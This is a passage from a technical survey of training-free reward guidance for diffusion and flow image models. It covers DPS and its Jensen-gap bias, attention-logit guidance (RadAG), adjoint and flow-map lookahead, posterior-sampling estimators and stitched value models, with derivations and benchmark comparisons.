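$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla V_t(x_t) = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big[x_0,\, e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\big]} = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\,\big(\hat{x}_0^\star - \hat{x}_0\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_0^\star$ is the posterior mean after reweighting each clean sample by $e^{r/\alpha}$. So ideal guidance is how far the reward moves the denoised estimate, up to a known factor. In the example, the reweighted mean is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, which gives 1.52 and again matches the earlier result.

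The division biases the zeroth-order estimate of the soft value, a problem the hard value doesn't have. With a single draw, the weight $e^{r/\alpha}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the estimate is a random direction that doesn't depend on the reward. In the two-point example, the estimate averages 0 with one draw, 0.76 with two and 1.24 with four, against a true value of 1.52. The hard-value estimate is 2 on every draw. Takakura and colleagues steer with the hard value because they can estimate it without bias from any number of posterior samples, although this means they no longer aim at the exact tilt. The first-order version of the soft estimate is also biased in general. In their test with Gaussian data and a linear reward, however, it had no bias because every sample had the same reward gradient and the weights made no difference, while the zeroth-order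 version had a large error.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stein Guidance without Gradients*, keep the soft value as the target and build Stein's identity into the sampling step itself. Their simplest sampler proposes two opposite candidates, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and $\mu - \sigma\varepsilon$, and picks one at random with probability proportional to $H = e^{V/\alpha}$ at that candidate. Writing $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the two values, the average next state is

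$$\mu + \sigma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\varepsilon\, \frac{H^+ - H^-}{H^+ + H^-}\Big] \approx \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\, \nabla V$$

which is the ideal shift for a small step. The sampler never computes a gradient, and two evaluations per step are enough to get the direction right on average. It does need a value function to evaluate, and any practical one is approximate. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate complete samples independently and accept or reject each with a probability that corrects for the accumulated error, so that with enough repetitions the output approaches the tilted distribution.

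## Differentiating the reward at the one-step denoised estimate

The current-state estimator, which evaluates the reward at the denoised estimate, is the simplest way to steer with reward gradients. Many image guidance methods build on it because it works with any differentiable reward model trained on clean images. However, each step needs a backward pass through the whole generator, and the gradient can be badly wrong early in sampling.

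### One guided step

Most image generators denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. Reward models usually expect pixels, so each guided step has to run the decoder too. For a flow model, a guided step from $t$ to an earlier time $t'$ goes as follows:

1. Run the generator on $x_t$ to get the velocity $v$, and compute the denoised estimate $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$.
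2. Decode $\hat{x}_0$ into an image.
3. Score the image with the reward model.
4. Differentiate the score with respect to $x_t$, working backward through the reward model, the decoder and the generator.
5. Take the normal sampling step and add the gradient, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_t$.

In symbols, with the decoder counted as part of $r$,

$$x_{t'} = x_t - (t - t')\,v + \lambda_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0) = A^\top \nabla r(\hat{x}_0)$$

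The matrix $A$ is the Jacobian of the denoised estimate $\hat{x}_0$ with respect to $x_t$. For a flow model it equals $I - t\,\partial v/\partial x_t$, and computing the second term requires the backward pass through the generator.

If $g_t$ were the exact gradient of the soft value, the theoretical strength for a deterministic sampler would be $\lambda_t = \frac{t - t'}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}$. In practice, users tune $\lambda_t$ for each reward. Kim writes the same correction as a shift of the denoised estimate by $\frac{t^2}{(1-t)\,\alpha}\, g_t$ before an ordinary step, which makes the errors easier to compare across noise levels.

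### DPS and its descendants

Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2022 as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). They designed it for inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, so their reward was the log-likelihood of the measurement given the clean image. Replacing that log-likelihood with a model of human preference turns DPS into reward guidance. Unlike classifier guidance, DPS needs no network trained on noisy images.

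*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) describes what the main successors added. Universal Guidance also optimises the denoised estimate directly and repeats each sampling step several times. FreeDoM repeats guided steps only within a chosen range of noise levels, a technique often called time travel because the sampler adds noise back and denoises again. To reduce bias, loss-guided diffusion (LGD) scores several random points around the denoised estimate instead of the estimate alone. NoiseTilt (2026) whitens the reward gradient and feeds it in through the random noise of each step. All these methods still backpropagate through the entire generator.

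### The reward of an average

We want the gradient of the hard value, which is the average reward over the posterior. DPS instead computes the gradient of the reward at the posterior mean. The difference between these two functions is called the Jensen gap, and it can be large for image rewards. If a noisy state could become an image with a cat on the left or one with a cat on the right, the posterior mean contains two faint cats, and its reward may differ from that of either possible image.

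Kim derives the resulting error in the gradient from the covariance identity for the hard value. Start by replacing the reward with its linear approximation at the denoised estimate:

$$\bar{r}(x_0) = r(\hat{x}_0) + \nabla r(\hat{x}_0) \cdot (x_0 - \hat{x}_0)$$

Only the last term varies with $x_0$, so $\mathrm{Cov}[x_0, \bar{r}(x_0) \mid x_t] = \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]\, \nabla r(\hat{x}_0)$. The Jacobian $A$ is itself $\frac{1-t}{t^2}\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]$ when the denoiser is exact. The DPS gradient is therefore

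$$g_t = A^\top \nabla r(\hat{x}_0) = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}\big[x_0,\, \bar{r}(x_0) \mid x_t\big]$$

The true gradient has the same form with $r$ in place of $\bar{r}$. Subtracting it leaves

$$g_t - \nabla V_t^{\text{hard}} = -\frac{1-t}{t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}\big[x_0,\, r(x_0) - \bar{r}(x_0) \mid x_t\big]$$

So the error comes entirely from the part of the reward that is nonlinear over the posterior, and the DPS gradient is exact for a linear reward. It is also exact for a quadratic reward if the posterior is symmetric about its mean, because the covariance then involves only third powers of $x_0 - \hat{x}_0$, which average to zero.

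The error can still matter at high noise, even though the factor $\frac{1-t}{t^2}$ shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 1, because the true gradient has the same factor and the step formula cancels it. Measured as a shift of the denoised estimate, the correct guidance for the hard value is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathrm{Cov}[x_0, r(x_0) \mid x_t]$, whereas DPS uses $\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathrm{Cov}[x_0, \bar{r}(x_0) \mid x_t]$. Near $t = 0$ the posterior is so narrow that any smooth reward is almost linear across it, so the two nearly agree. At high noise the posterior can span several modes of the data, and the slope of the reward at their centre may be a poor guide to which mode has the highest reward.

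The two-point example shows how severe this can be. At $t = 0.5$ the hard value is $\tanh(2x_t)$, the same as the denoised estimate, but because the reward is $x^3$, DPS differentiates $\tanh^3(2x_t)$. By the chain rule its gradient is the true one multiplied by $3\hat{x}_0^2$:

| Noisy state at t = 0.5 | Denoised estimate | True hard value gradient | DPS gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
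| 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

At $x_t = 0$ the two outcomes are equally likely and guidance would help most, but DPS gives none because $x^3$ is flat at 0. Once the sample is likely to end at +1, the DPS gradient is up to three times too large. At higher noise, DPS underestimates the gradient over more of the typical states. At $t = 0.9$ and $x_t = 1$, for example, the denoised estimate is 0.12 and DPS gives about 5% of the true gradient.

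The rewards $x$ and $x^3$ agree on both possible outcomes, so they define the same value function and the same steering problem. At $x_t = 0$, however, DPS gives the correct hard gradient of 2 with the reward $x$ but gives 0 with $x^3$. Its guidance depends on how the reward behaves at points that never occur in the data, and training a reward model on real images doesn't ensure that it behaves sensibly there.

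Even for a linear reward, DPS is exact only for the hard value, so it can still miss the reward-tilted distribution. In a two-dimensional test with a linear reward, Lee and colleagues found a severe bias at high noise in a first-order estimator that looks one step ahead. The Jensen gap is zero for a linear reward, so the bias must have another source, most likely the gap between the hard value and the soft value that defined their ground truth.

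Kim's experiments test the nonlinear error more directly. In a two-dimensional mixture where the exact gradient is known, the DPS gradient became less aligned with it as the noise grew, and the guided samples clustered toward the centre of the rewarded mode. For the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the exact value is unknown, so Kim applied a single guided step at each noise level and measured the gain in HPSv2, a score that predicts human preferences between images. A DPS step at high noise raised the score less than half as much as one at low noise.

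A full run of DPS can still be effective. On the same model, it raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.361 over 200 prompts, probably because the later steps have good gradients and can still improve texture, colour and detail. On another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the score rose only from 0.298 to 0.320, and the guided images scored slightly lower than unguided ones on GenEval, which checks for the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

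### Attempts to remove the bias

LGD is a natural repair because the ideal guidance averages over the posterior, which LGD approximates as a Gaussian centred on the denoised estimate, with a width the user chooses. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this approximation works in one dimension but fails for images. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from such a Gaussian lie on a thin spherical shell around its centre. Realistic images consistent with the noisy state are unlikely to lie on that shell, so LGD mostly scores the denoised estimate with random noise added.

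Two fine-tuning methods, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, try to learn the missing part instead. They write the value gradient as

$$\nabla V_t(x_t) = \gamma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} r(\hat{x}_0) + g_\phi(x_t)$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a fixed weight and $g_\phi$ is a small neural network. Lee and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained $g_\phi$ would make the estimator unbiased. In practice, they found that its output was negligible next to the reward gradient throughout sampling, in both methods.

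They trace the failure to the training signal. The main loss acts on $g_\phi$ only at the end of sampling, where the denoised estimate is already the finished image and the correct residual is zero. Nothing directly trains the network's output at intermediate noise levels, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, so $g_\phi$ settles near zero everywhere. Removing $g_\phi$ shortened training and left the trade-off between reward and closeness to the pretrained model about as good as before.

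In one comparison, however, where Lee and colleagues trained on the preference reward HPSv2.1, the full version of VGG-Flow achieved a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift from the pretrained model than the version without $g_\phi$. It needed about twice the memory, and VGG-Flow's results varied more between random seeds than those of the other baselines. The evidence against these particular networks doesn't rule out learned corrections in general, and Lee and colleagues suggest that better training targets might help.

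These methods limit the damage from the bias mainly through the weight $\gamma_t$. VGG-Flow uses $(1-t)^2$, which is 0.25 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $t = 0.9$. This suppresses the unreliable gradients, but it also removes most of the steering at the noise levels where a model settles the layout of an image. This loss of steering is easy to miss when the reward mainly concerns aesthetics. When Lee and colleagues used prompts specifying particular objects and arrangements, the performance of the original designs dropped sharply.

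### High scores without the intended content

Following the reward gradient can also fail even when the denoised estimate is accurate. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, tiny pixel changes that drastically alter the classifier's output but not what a person sees. Guidance repeatedly moves the sample in the direction that raises the reward fastest, and an attacker could construct such a perturbation in the same way.

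Shen and colleagues demonstrate the problem by using ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images, to guide a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird". In one run, the classifier's loss fell to about its level on real photographs of indigo birds, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have counted the run as a success, but the finished image contained no indigo bird.

They then removed the diffusion model and took 1,000 steps along the classifier's gradient, starting from a random background. A classifier trained on noisy images produced patterns that resembled the target class, while the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. They attribute the difference to training on noisy images, which smooths the classifier. If a loss is bounded by $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, so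 a tiny perturbation can't change that average much. This limit doesn't apply to a classifier trained only on clean images.

Averaging an ordinary classifier over noisy copies of each image would provide the same smoothing but require an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-outs of the denoised estimate. With ten transformations per step, the colour and shape of the target object began to appear in the gradients. The averaging makes it harder to raise the score through a fragile pixel pattern, but it doesn't correct the Jensen gap, because the classifier still scores transformed copies of a blurred average.

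Shen and colleagues' second remedy is to set the guidance strength with a Polyak step size, a rule from optimisation that adapts each step to the size of the current gradient, here relative to the size of the noise the network predicts. Rougher gradients need smaller steps, so a sampler with a fixed number of steps may finish before the guidance takes effect. With 50 steps, FreeDoM could not make a face model produce left-facing portraits when the model's unguided samples mostly faced right, and the Polyak step size fixed this.

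### Keeping guidance within the data

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a reward gradient can point directly out of that region. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified case in which all the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They write each sample as $x_0 = Bu$, where $B$ is a matrix whose columns span the subspace and $u$ is a random vector with fewer entries than $x_0$.

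Suppose the reward is $r(x) = g \cdot x$, with $g$ perpendicular to the subspace. Every real sample then has a reward of 0, so there is nothing to gain by steering. A sampler that adds the raw gradient still pushes along $g$ at each step. Guo and colleagues prove that the finished samples keep a substantial component along $g$, because the pretrained score pulls them back only partially.

Differentiating through the denoised estimate avoids this. Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting guidance lies in the subspace for any distribution of $u$, and the covariance formula for the Jacobian explains why. Since $\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t] = B\, \mathrm{Cov}[u \mid x_t]\, B^\top$, multiplying any vector by $A^\top$ produces a combination of the columns of $B$. The Jacobian thus removes the components of the gradient along which the clean sample can no longer vary. In the example, $B^\top g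 = 0$, so the guidance vanishes, as it should.

A simulation tested the theory on a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. The alternative method also evaluated the reward at the denoised estimate but left out the Jacobian, and its samples ended up much further from the subspace.

An image can stay in the subspace and still be unrealistic, because most points in the subspace may be improbable. When Guo and colleagues applied their guidance repeatedly to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an artificial reward, the images became more abstract as the reward rose.

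### Shortcuts around the generator's backward pass

The Jacobian is also the most compute-intensive part of the calculation, and several methods replace it with something that takes less compute. The most drastic option is to set $A$ to the identity matrix. The sampler then computes the gradient of the reward at the denoised estimate and applies it directly to the noisy state, with no backward pass through the generator. FlowChef does this for image models.

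*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to robot control under the name QGF. The flow model generates actions, and a critic network predicts how much future reward an action will bring. Including the Jacobian made the guidance more sensitive to noise in its input and led to actions that the critic rated lower. Regularising the Jacobian also helped, which suggests the problem lies in the trained network's derivatives, since training fits only its outputs.

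Kim compared the two versions on robot-manipulation benchmarks, using the same critic for both:

| Guidance | Success on LIBERO | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.6% |
| Full Jacobian | 65.3% | 45.7% |
| Identity in place of the Jacobian (QGF) | 65.7% | 47.1% |

The identity did at least as well on average, although the difference on LIBERO is too small to mean much. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Guo and colleagues, because the settings differ. Their proof assumes an exact score, so it does not cover errors in a trained network's derivatives. A short sequence of robot actions also has far fewer dimensions than an image, so guidance can move samples away from the data in fewer ways. The identity is therefore riskier for images than the robot results suggest.

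*Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (2025) keeps an approximation to the Jacobian, in a method called LAGS. Tweedie's formula gives $A = \frac{1}{a_t}(I + b_t^2 \nabla s_t)$, and the product of $\nabla s_t$ with a vector is the rate at which the score changes in that vector's direction. Two score evaluations can estimate it. With $u = \nabla r(\hat{x}_0)$ and a small number $\delta$,

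$$A^\top u \approx \frac{1}{a_t}\Big(u + b_t^2\, \frac{s_t(x_t + \delta u) - s_t(x_t)}{\delta}\Big)$$

The sampler already computes $s_t(x_t)$, so the shortcut adds one forward pass per step and removes the generator's backward pass.

The formula estimates $Au$ rather than $A^\top u$. For an exact score the two are equal, because $\nabla s_t$ is a matrix of second derivatives and therefore symmetric. A trained network's Jacobian may not be symmetric. Kim found strong asymmetry in Stable Diffusion 3.5 under classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making images follow their prompts. This guidance extrapolates from the network's prediction without the prompt past its prediction with the prompt. In a lookahead method that uses a similar Jacobian product, replacing the transposed matrix with the untransposed one lowered the HPSv2 score from 0.382 to 0.368. Removing the Jacobian term gave 0.365,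 so the approximation lost most of the term's benefit on that model. Kim ran this comparison with a single random seed and did not test LAGS itself.

### Stopping at an attention layer

RadAG (Jeon and Kim, November 2026) computes an exact reward gradient but stops the backward pass near the generator's output. It relies on the structure of transformers, the networks used in most recent image generators. A transformer passes its input through a sequence of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which computes raw scores called attention logits. These scores determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch and on the words of the prompt.

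Jeon and Kim first checked where the reward is sensitive to these logits. For a query patch on an object, about 55% of the image patches with the largest reward gradients were on the same object, which covered only 15% of the image on average. Changing the logits should therefore affect the parts of an image that influence the reward.

One step of RadAG works as follows:

1. Run the generator, and store the input to one late block.
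2. Decode and score the denoised estimate, then differentiate back only as far as that block's attention logits.
3. Normalise the gradient, and move the logits a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the reward.
4. Rerun the generator from the stored block onward with the altered logits, which gives a deliberately worse velocity, $v_{\text{adv}}$.
5. Take the sampling step with $v + w\,(v - v_{\text{adv}})$, which moves away from the worse prediction.

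The last step has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but with a low-reward prediction in place of the prediction without a prompt. Jeon and Kim prove that if the change to the logits is small, the reward of the denoised estimate rises by $w$ times the amount the altered logits lower it. The proof does not strictly cover the larger changes they use in practice. It also concerns the reward of the denoised estimate, so RadAG inherits the Jensen gap from DPS.

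The main tests used two sizes of FLUX.2-klein, a model that generates an image in only four steps, on 5,000 captions. Jeon and Kim guided the models with PickScore, another model of human preference, and separately with an aesthetic predictor:

| Method | PickScore, 4B model | PickScore, 9B model | Aesthetic score, 4B model | Aesthetic score, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 23.07 | 5.29 | 5.40 |
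| DPS | 23.03 | 23.21 | 5.34 | 5.43 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 24.00 | 6.15 | 6.09 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 24.65 | 6.38 | 6.26 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 25.48 | 6.52 | 6.62 |

RadAG reached the highest target score in every column. Its backward pass through the generator was more than six times faster than DPS's, because on the smaller model it covers only the last 4 of 25 blocks. Total time per image was 30 to 40% lower than for DPS. Scores from reward models not used for guidance generally held steady or improved, which makes it less likely that RadAG merely exploited the target reward.

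DPS hardly changed the scores here, but small corrections accumulate little over four steps. On SDXL, an older model that Jeon and Kim ran for 25 steps, DPS raised PickScore from 22.43 to 24.69. NoiseTilt and FreeDoM also differentiate the reward at the denoised estimate and did far better than DPS on FLUX.2-klein, so how a sampler applies the gradient can matter as much as the gradient itself.

Applying the same construction to other quantities inside the attention layer worked about as well as applying it to the attention logits, with PickScores between 25.07 and 25.43, against 25.29 for the logits. Perturbing the output of the whole block gave only 24.49. Using later blocks took less compute and was more effective than using earlier ones.

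RadAG's advantage depends on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with 25 steps, FreeDoM reached a higher PickScore than RadAG, 25.59 against 25.27, but took 2.3 times as long. SDXL is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the image and then enlarges it. The block that worked best for RadAG is in the middle of this network, so the backward pass must cross the entire enlarging half. As a result, RadAG took about as long as DPS on SDXL and scored slightly lower, at 24.56.

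Jeon and Kim also used RadAG to make looping videos, with a reward for matching the first and last frames. RadAG matched them more closely than Frame Guidance, a method that backpropagates through the whole generator up to seven times per step, and ran 3.4 times faster. But both methods cut motion to a little over 40% of its unguided level, since the easiest way to make the two frames match is to reduce the motion between them.

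## Deeper lookahead and learned value models

Evaluating the reward at the denoised estimate is unreliable at high noise. A sampler can instead continue denoising to clean samples and differentiate the reward there, or use a network trained to predict the reward from noisy states. Both approaches still give gradients, but each introduces errors. One recent method combines a short lookahead with a learned value model to keep those errors small.

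### Differentiating through the remaining trajectory

The most direct fix is to run the deterministic sampler from $x_t$ to the end, score the finished sample, and differentiate that score back through every remaining step. For a flow model with steps of size $\Delta t$, the chain rule gives

$$g_t = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla r(x_0), \qquad \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_t} = (I - \Delta t\, J_1)(I - \Delta t\, J_2)\cdots(I - \Delta t\, J_i)$$

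where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the velocity at time $t_k$. DOODL and D-Flow use the same kind of gradient to optimise the starting noise instead of correcting each step.

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's activations at every step, so memory use grows with the length of the trajectory. Memory is already tight for large image generators. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had to reduce the images from 768 × 1360 pixels to 672 × 672 when adding reward gradients to the image model FLUX.

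The adjoint method avoids most of the storage. It carries a single vector, the costate $\lambda$, backward along the trajectory, starting from $\lambda_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$ and applying

$$\lambda_{t_k} = (I - \Delta t\, J_k)^\top \lambda_{t_{k-1}}$$

until it reaches the current state. Each update involves the network at only one state, so the sampler can save the states and recompute the activations one step at a time. The compute cost remains. Steering recomputes the gradient at every step, so a 50-step sampler would need 50 backward passes through the generator for the first correction, 49 for the next, and 1,275 in total.

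Long products of Jacobians are also numerically unstable, since small amplifications at each step can compound into a very large gradient. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (Go, Chung et al., 2026) notes that, for this reason, fine-tuning methods that backpropagate through sampling often do so only through the last few sampling steps. They therefore miss the high-noise steps, where the denoised estimate is least reliable and a better gradient would help most.

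Adjoint guidance flow (AGF), a method for robot policies, computes costates along sampled trajectories during training and fits a small network to predict them. Guidance then needs no backward pass when the robot acts.

However, even a perfectly computed trajectory gradient differs from the value gradient, because a deterministic trajectory leads to one finished sample and the value averages over all of them. Kim works out the difference for a linear reward and Gaussian data with standard deviation $\sigma$, a case in which DPS gives the hard value gradient exactly. The trajectory gradient is too large by a factor of

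$$\rho_t = \frac{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2}}{(1-t)\,\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, this factor is 1.01 at $t = 0.1$, 1.4 at $t = 0.5$ and about 9 at $t = 0.9$. Carefully tuning the guidance strength could correct for it here, but when the data have several modes, the direction also becomes less accurate. In Kim's two-dimensional mixture, the costate lost alignment with the exact gradient faster than DPS did as the noise grew, and AGF placed many samples where there are almost no data. Even a full lookahead is therefore inadequate if it ignores the randomness of the outcome.

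### Flow maps

A flow map removes the long chain of steps. It is a network that jumps directly from the state at time $t$ to the state that the deterministic sampler would reach at an earlier time $s$:

$$X_{t \to s}(x_t) = x_t - (t - s)\, \bar{v}_{t,s}(x_t)$$

Here $\bar{v}_{t,s}$ is the average velocity between the two times. An ordinary sampling step has the same form but uses the velocity at $x_t$, so it is accurate only over short distances.

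*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions that training has to enforce. For very short jumps, the average velocity must equal the usual velocity. Jumping from $t$ to $u$ and then from $u$ to $s$ must also end in the same place as jumping from $t$ to $s$ directly. Training can start from data or distil a pretrained flow model.

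With $s = 0$, the map returns a sharp final sample, whereas the denoised estimate would be a blend of possible samples. Flow map reward guidance, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026, differentiates the reward at this final sample and backpropagates the gradient through the map. This takes one backward pass through one network instead of a chain of backward passes.

According to Kim, this is the gradient that AGF learns to predict, so it shares the bias of the trajectory gradient. In the earlier example of a cat on the left or right, the flow map returns only one of the two pictures. Its gradient shows how to improve that picture but gives little information about whether the other would have scored higher. This bias partly reflects a difference in aim, because flow map reward guidance comes from a deterministic control problem, not from the reward-tilted distribution.

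### Differentiable samples from the posterior

To estimate the value gradient, a map needs its own source of randomness. Suppose $x_0 = \Phi(\varepsilon; t, x_t)$ is a sample from the posterior whenever $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and that $\Phi$ is differentiable in $x_t$. Drawing $K$ samples then gives a first-order estimate of the soft value gradient:

$$\nabla V_t(x_t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(x_0^{(k)}\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r(x_0^{(k)})/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r(x_0^{(j)})/\alpha}}$$

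The estimate approaches the exact gradient as $K$ grows, although some bias remains with few samples.

GLASS Flows draws such samples from an ordinary pretrained model without any further training. It starts from fresh noise and runs a second, inner flow that ends at a clean sample consistent with $x_t$. At each inner step, the sampler holds two noisy views of the same clean sample, the outer state $x_t$ and the inner state $\bar{x}_s$, but the network accepts only one. Since the noise in both is Gaussian, a weighted average retains everything they reveal about the clean sample:

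$$S = \frac{(a_t/b_t^2)\, x_t + (a_s/b_s^2)\, \bar{x}_s}{a_t^2/b_t^2 + a_s^2/b_s^2}$$

This average equals $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise, and its signal-to-noise ratio is the sum of the two originals. The sampler therefore finds the time $t^*$ at which

$$\frac{a_{t^*}^2}{b_{t^*}^2} = \frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2} + \frac{a_s^2}{b_s^2}$$

and gives the network $a_{t^*} S$ at that time. Two views at noise level 0.5, for example, are as informative as one at 0.41.

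Holderrieth and colleagues tested this on a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They added noise to images and drew posterior samples with GLASS Flows and with the usual stochastic sampler, using between 2 and 50 steps. With few steps, GLASS Flows produced clearly more realistic images. Its value estimates also correlated better with a reference computed from 200 samples of 200 steps each.

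Each posterior sample still takes several network calls, and differentiating through the inner flow would bring back the long chain of Jacobians. The paper's main application avoids this differentiation by using the samples in a particle method, which runs several candidates in parallel and repeatedly replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Adding reward gradients to this already good search helped fairly little, raising the score on ImageReward, another model of human preference, from 1.45 to 1.52 and GenEval accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1%.

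Meta Flow Maps make the posterior sampler fast enough to differentiate. Training on data starts by adding noise to a clean image twice, independently. The network receives one noisy copy as context and learns to move the other toward the clean image. Given the context, the clean image is a random draw from the posterior, so the network learns to sample from the posterior without anyone having to compute it. Flow-map training then compresses the process into a single step. When a pretrained model is available, the inner flow from GLASS Flows can serve as the teacher instead.

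Potaptchik and colleagues first steered a two-dimensional mixture toward a target they could calculate exactly. DPS put far too many samples in the largest mode, while Meta Flow Maps came closer to the target even with two to four posterior samples per step. They also compared first-order and zeroth-order estimates that used the same posterior sampler. With 128 samples per step, the distance to the target fell from 2.49 without guidance to 0.51 with reward gradients and 0.29 with reward scores alone. On handwritten digits, however, reward gradients performed clearly better.

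This reversal fits what we know about the two estimators. Between well-separated modes, the map resembles the steep ramp described earlier, where derivatives are unreliable. A batch of 128 scores is plenty in two dimensions, but an image has far more directions to search, so scores alone carry much less information about each one.

On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, a single steered trajectory achieved higher rewards than the best of 1,000 unguided samples, across several reward models. The main drawback is the need to train the stochastic flow map, which also loses a little image quality. Potaptchik and colleagues' stochastic map had an FID of 1.97, compared with 1.51 for four-step samples from the deterministic map they started from. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better.

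Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed almost the same idea at the same time in *Diamond Maps*, which distills GLASS Flows into a one-step posterior sampler. They also propose Weighted Diamond Maps, a variant that works with an existing flow map. It adds noise to $x_t$ and then maps the noisier state to a clean sample, so different noise leads to different samples.

These samples don't follow the posterior, because the added noise erases some of what $x_t$ revealed. The method therefore gives more weight to samples that could plausibly have produced $x_t$. The logarithm of each weight includes

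$$\frac{r(x_0)}{\alpha} - \frac{\|x_t - a_t x_0\|^2}{2 b_t^2}$$

along with terms computed from the score, and a matching correction enters the gradient. With all of these terms, the estimate converges to the exact value gradient. In a demonstration with a reward for blue pixels, leaving them out turned almost the entire image blue, while the corrected version kept the image more realistic.

The distance term grows with the number of dimensions and overwhelms the reward for large images. For their high-resolution experiments, Holderrieth and colleagues therefore computed the weights from the reward alone and rescaled each part of the gradient to the same length. The convergence proof does not cover this version.

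It nevertheless worked well. They guided two fast image models with a combination of four preference and text-matching rewards and measured GenEval, which was not part of the reward:

| Method | SANA-Sprint | FLUX flow map |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Reward gradient at the flow map's endpoint | not tested | 0.74 |
| Best of many unguided samples | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ReNO, which optimises the starting noise | 0.81 | not tested |
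| Weighted Diamond Maps | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The endpoint method in the table is an earlier one by Sabour and colleagues, not flow map reward guidance, but it also relies on a single deterministic endpoint. Giving it more steps eventually made it worse, whereas Weighted Diamond Maps kept improving as the number of posterior samples rose to 64. This supports averaging over outcomes, but the comparison is uneven because Weighted Diamond Maps took 483 seconds per image and the endpoint method took 46. The original FLUX.1-dev also scores 0.68 without guidance, so about half of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79 only recovers what the model lost when it was distilled into a flow map.

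### Training a value model on noisy states

A learned value model predicts the reward directly from $x_t$, so computing its gradient requires no lookahead or backward pass through the whole generator. Classifier guidance did this for class labels, but modern preference models are much larger than those classifiers, and retraining one on noisy inputs for every generator would take a lot of compute.

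StitchVM, which Go and colleagues introduced in May 2026, builds the value model out of two networks that already exist. The early layers of the generator can read noisy latents, and the late layers of a reward model can turn image features into a score. StitchVM joins them with a small connecting layer:

$$V_\psi(x_t, t) = \text{reward tail}\big(\text{connecting layer}(\text{generator head}(x_t, t))\big)$$

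To decide where to cut the networks, Go and colleagues try many pairs of layers. For each pair, they fit the linear map that best converts the generator's features for a noisy latent into the reward model's features for the corresponding clean image. The fit has a closed-form solution, so the search is fast. They keep the pair with the smallest error and then train the connecting layer and the reward tail on

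$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\psi(x_t, t) - r(x_0))^2\big]$$

where $x_0$ is a training image and $x_t$ is a noisy version of it. The training images need no labels because the original reward model supplies the targets. The prediction that minimises this loss is the hard value. Go and colleagues chose it over the soft value because training was more stable. At 512 × 512 pixels, building one value model for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 10 hours on a single GPU.

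The resulting models lose little accuracy until the noise is heavy. HPSv3, a preference model built on a vision-language model, picks the image that people preferred in 85.5% of pairs of clean images. When it was stitched to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its accuracy was 84.5% at noise level 0.5, 80.9% at 0.75 and 75.7% at 0.9. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since a very noisy latent does not determine the finished image.

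For guidance, Go and colleagues replaced the DPS gradient with the gradient of StitchVM. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 as the reward, the score was 0.283 without guidance, 0.335 with DPS and 0.348 with StitchVM. ImageReward, which they did not optimise, rose from 0.96 with DPS to 1.22 with StitchVM.

Kim's rerun of the comparison is less favourable to StitchVM. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, StitchVM narrowly beat DPS on HPSv2 but lowered GenEval accuracy, which DPS slightly raised. On FLUX.1-dev, StitchVM scored 0.314 on HPSv2, below DPS.

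### When the training data differ from the generator's samples

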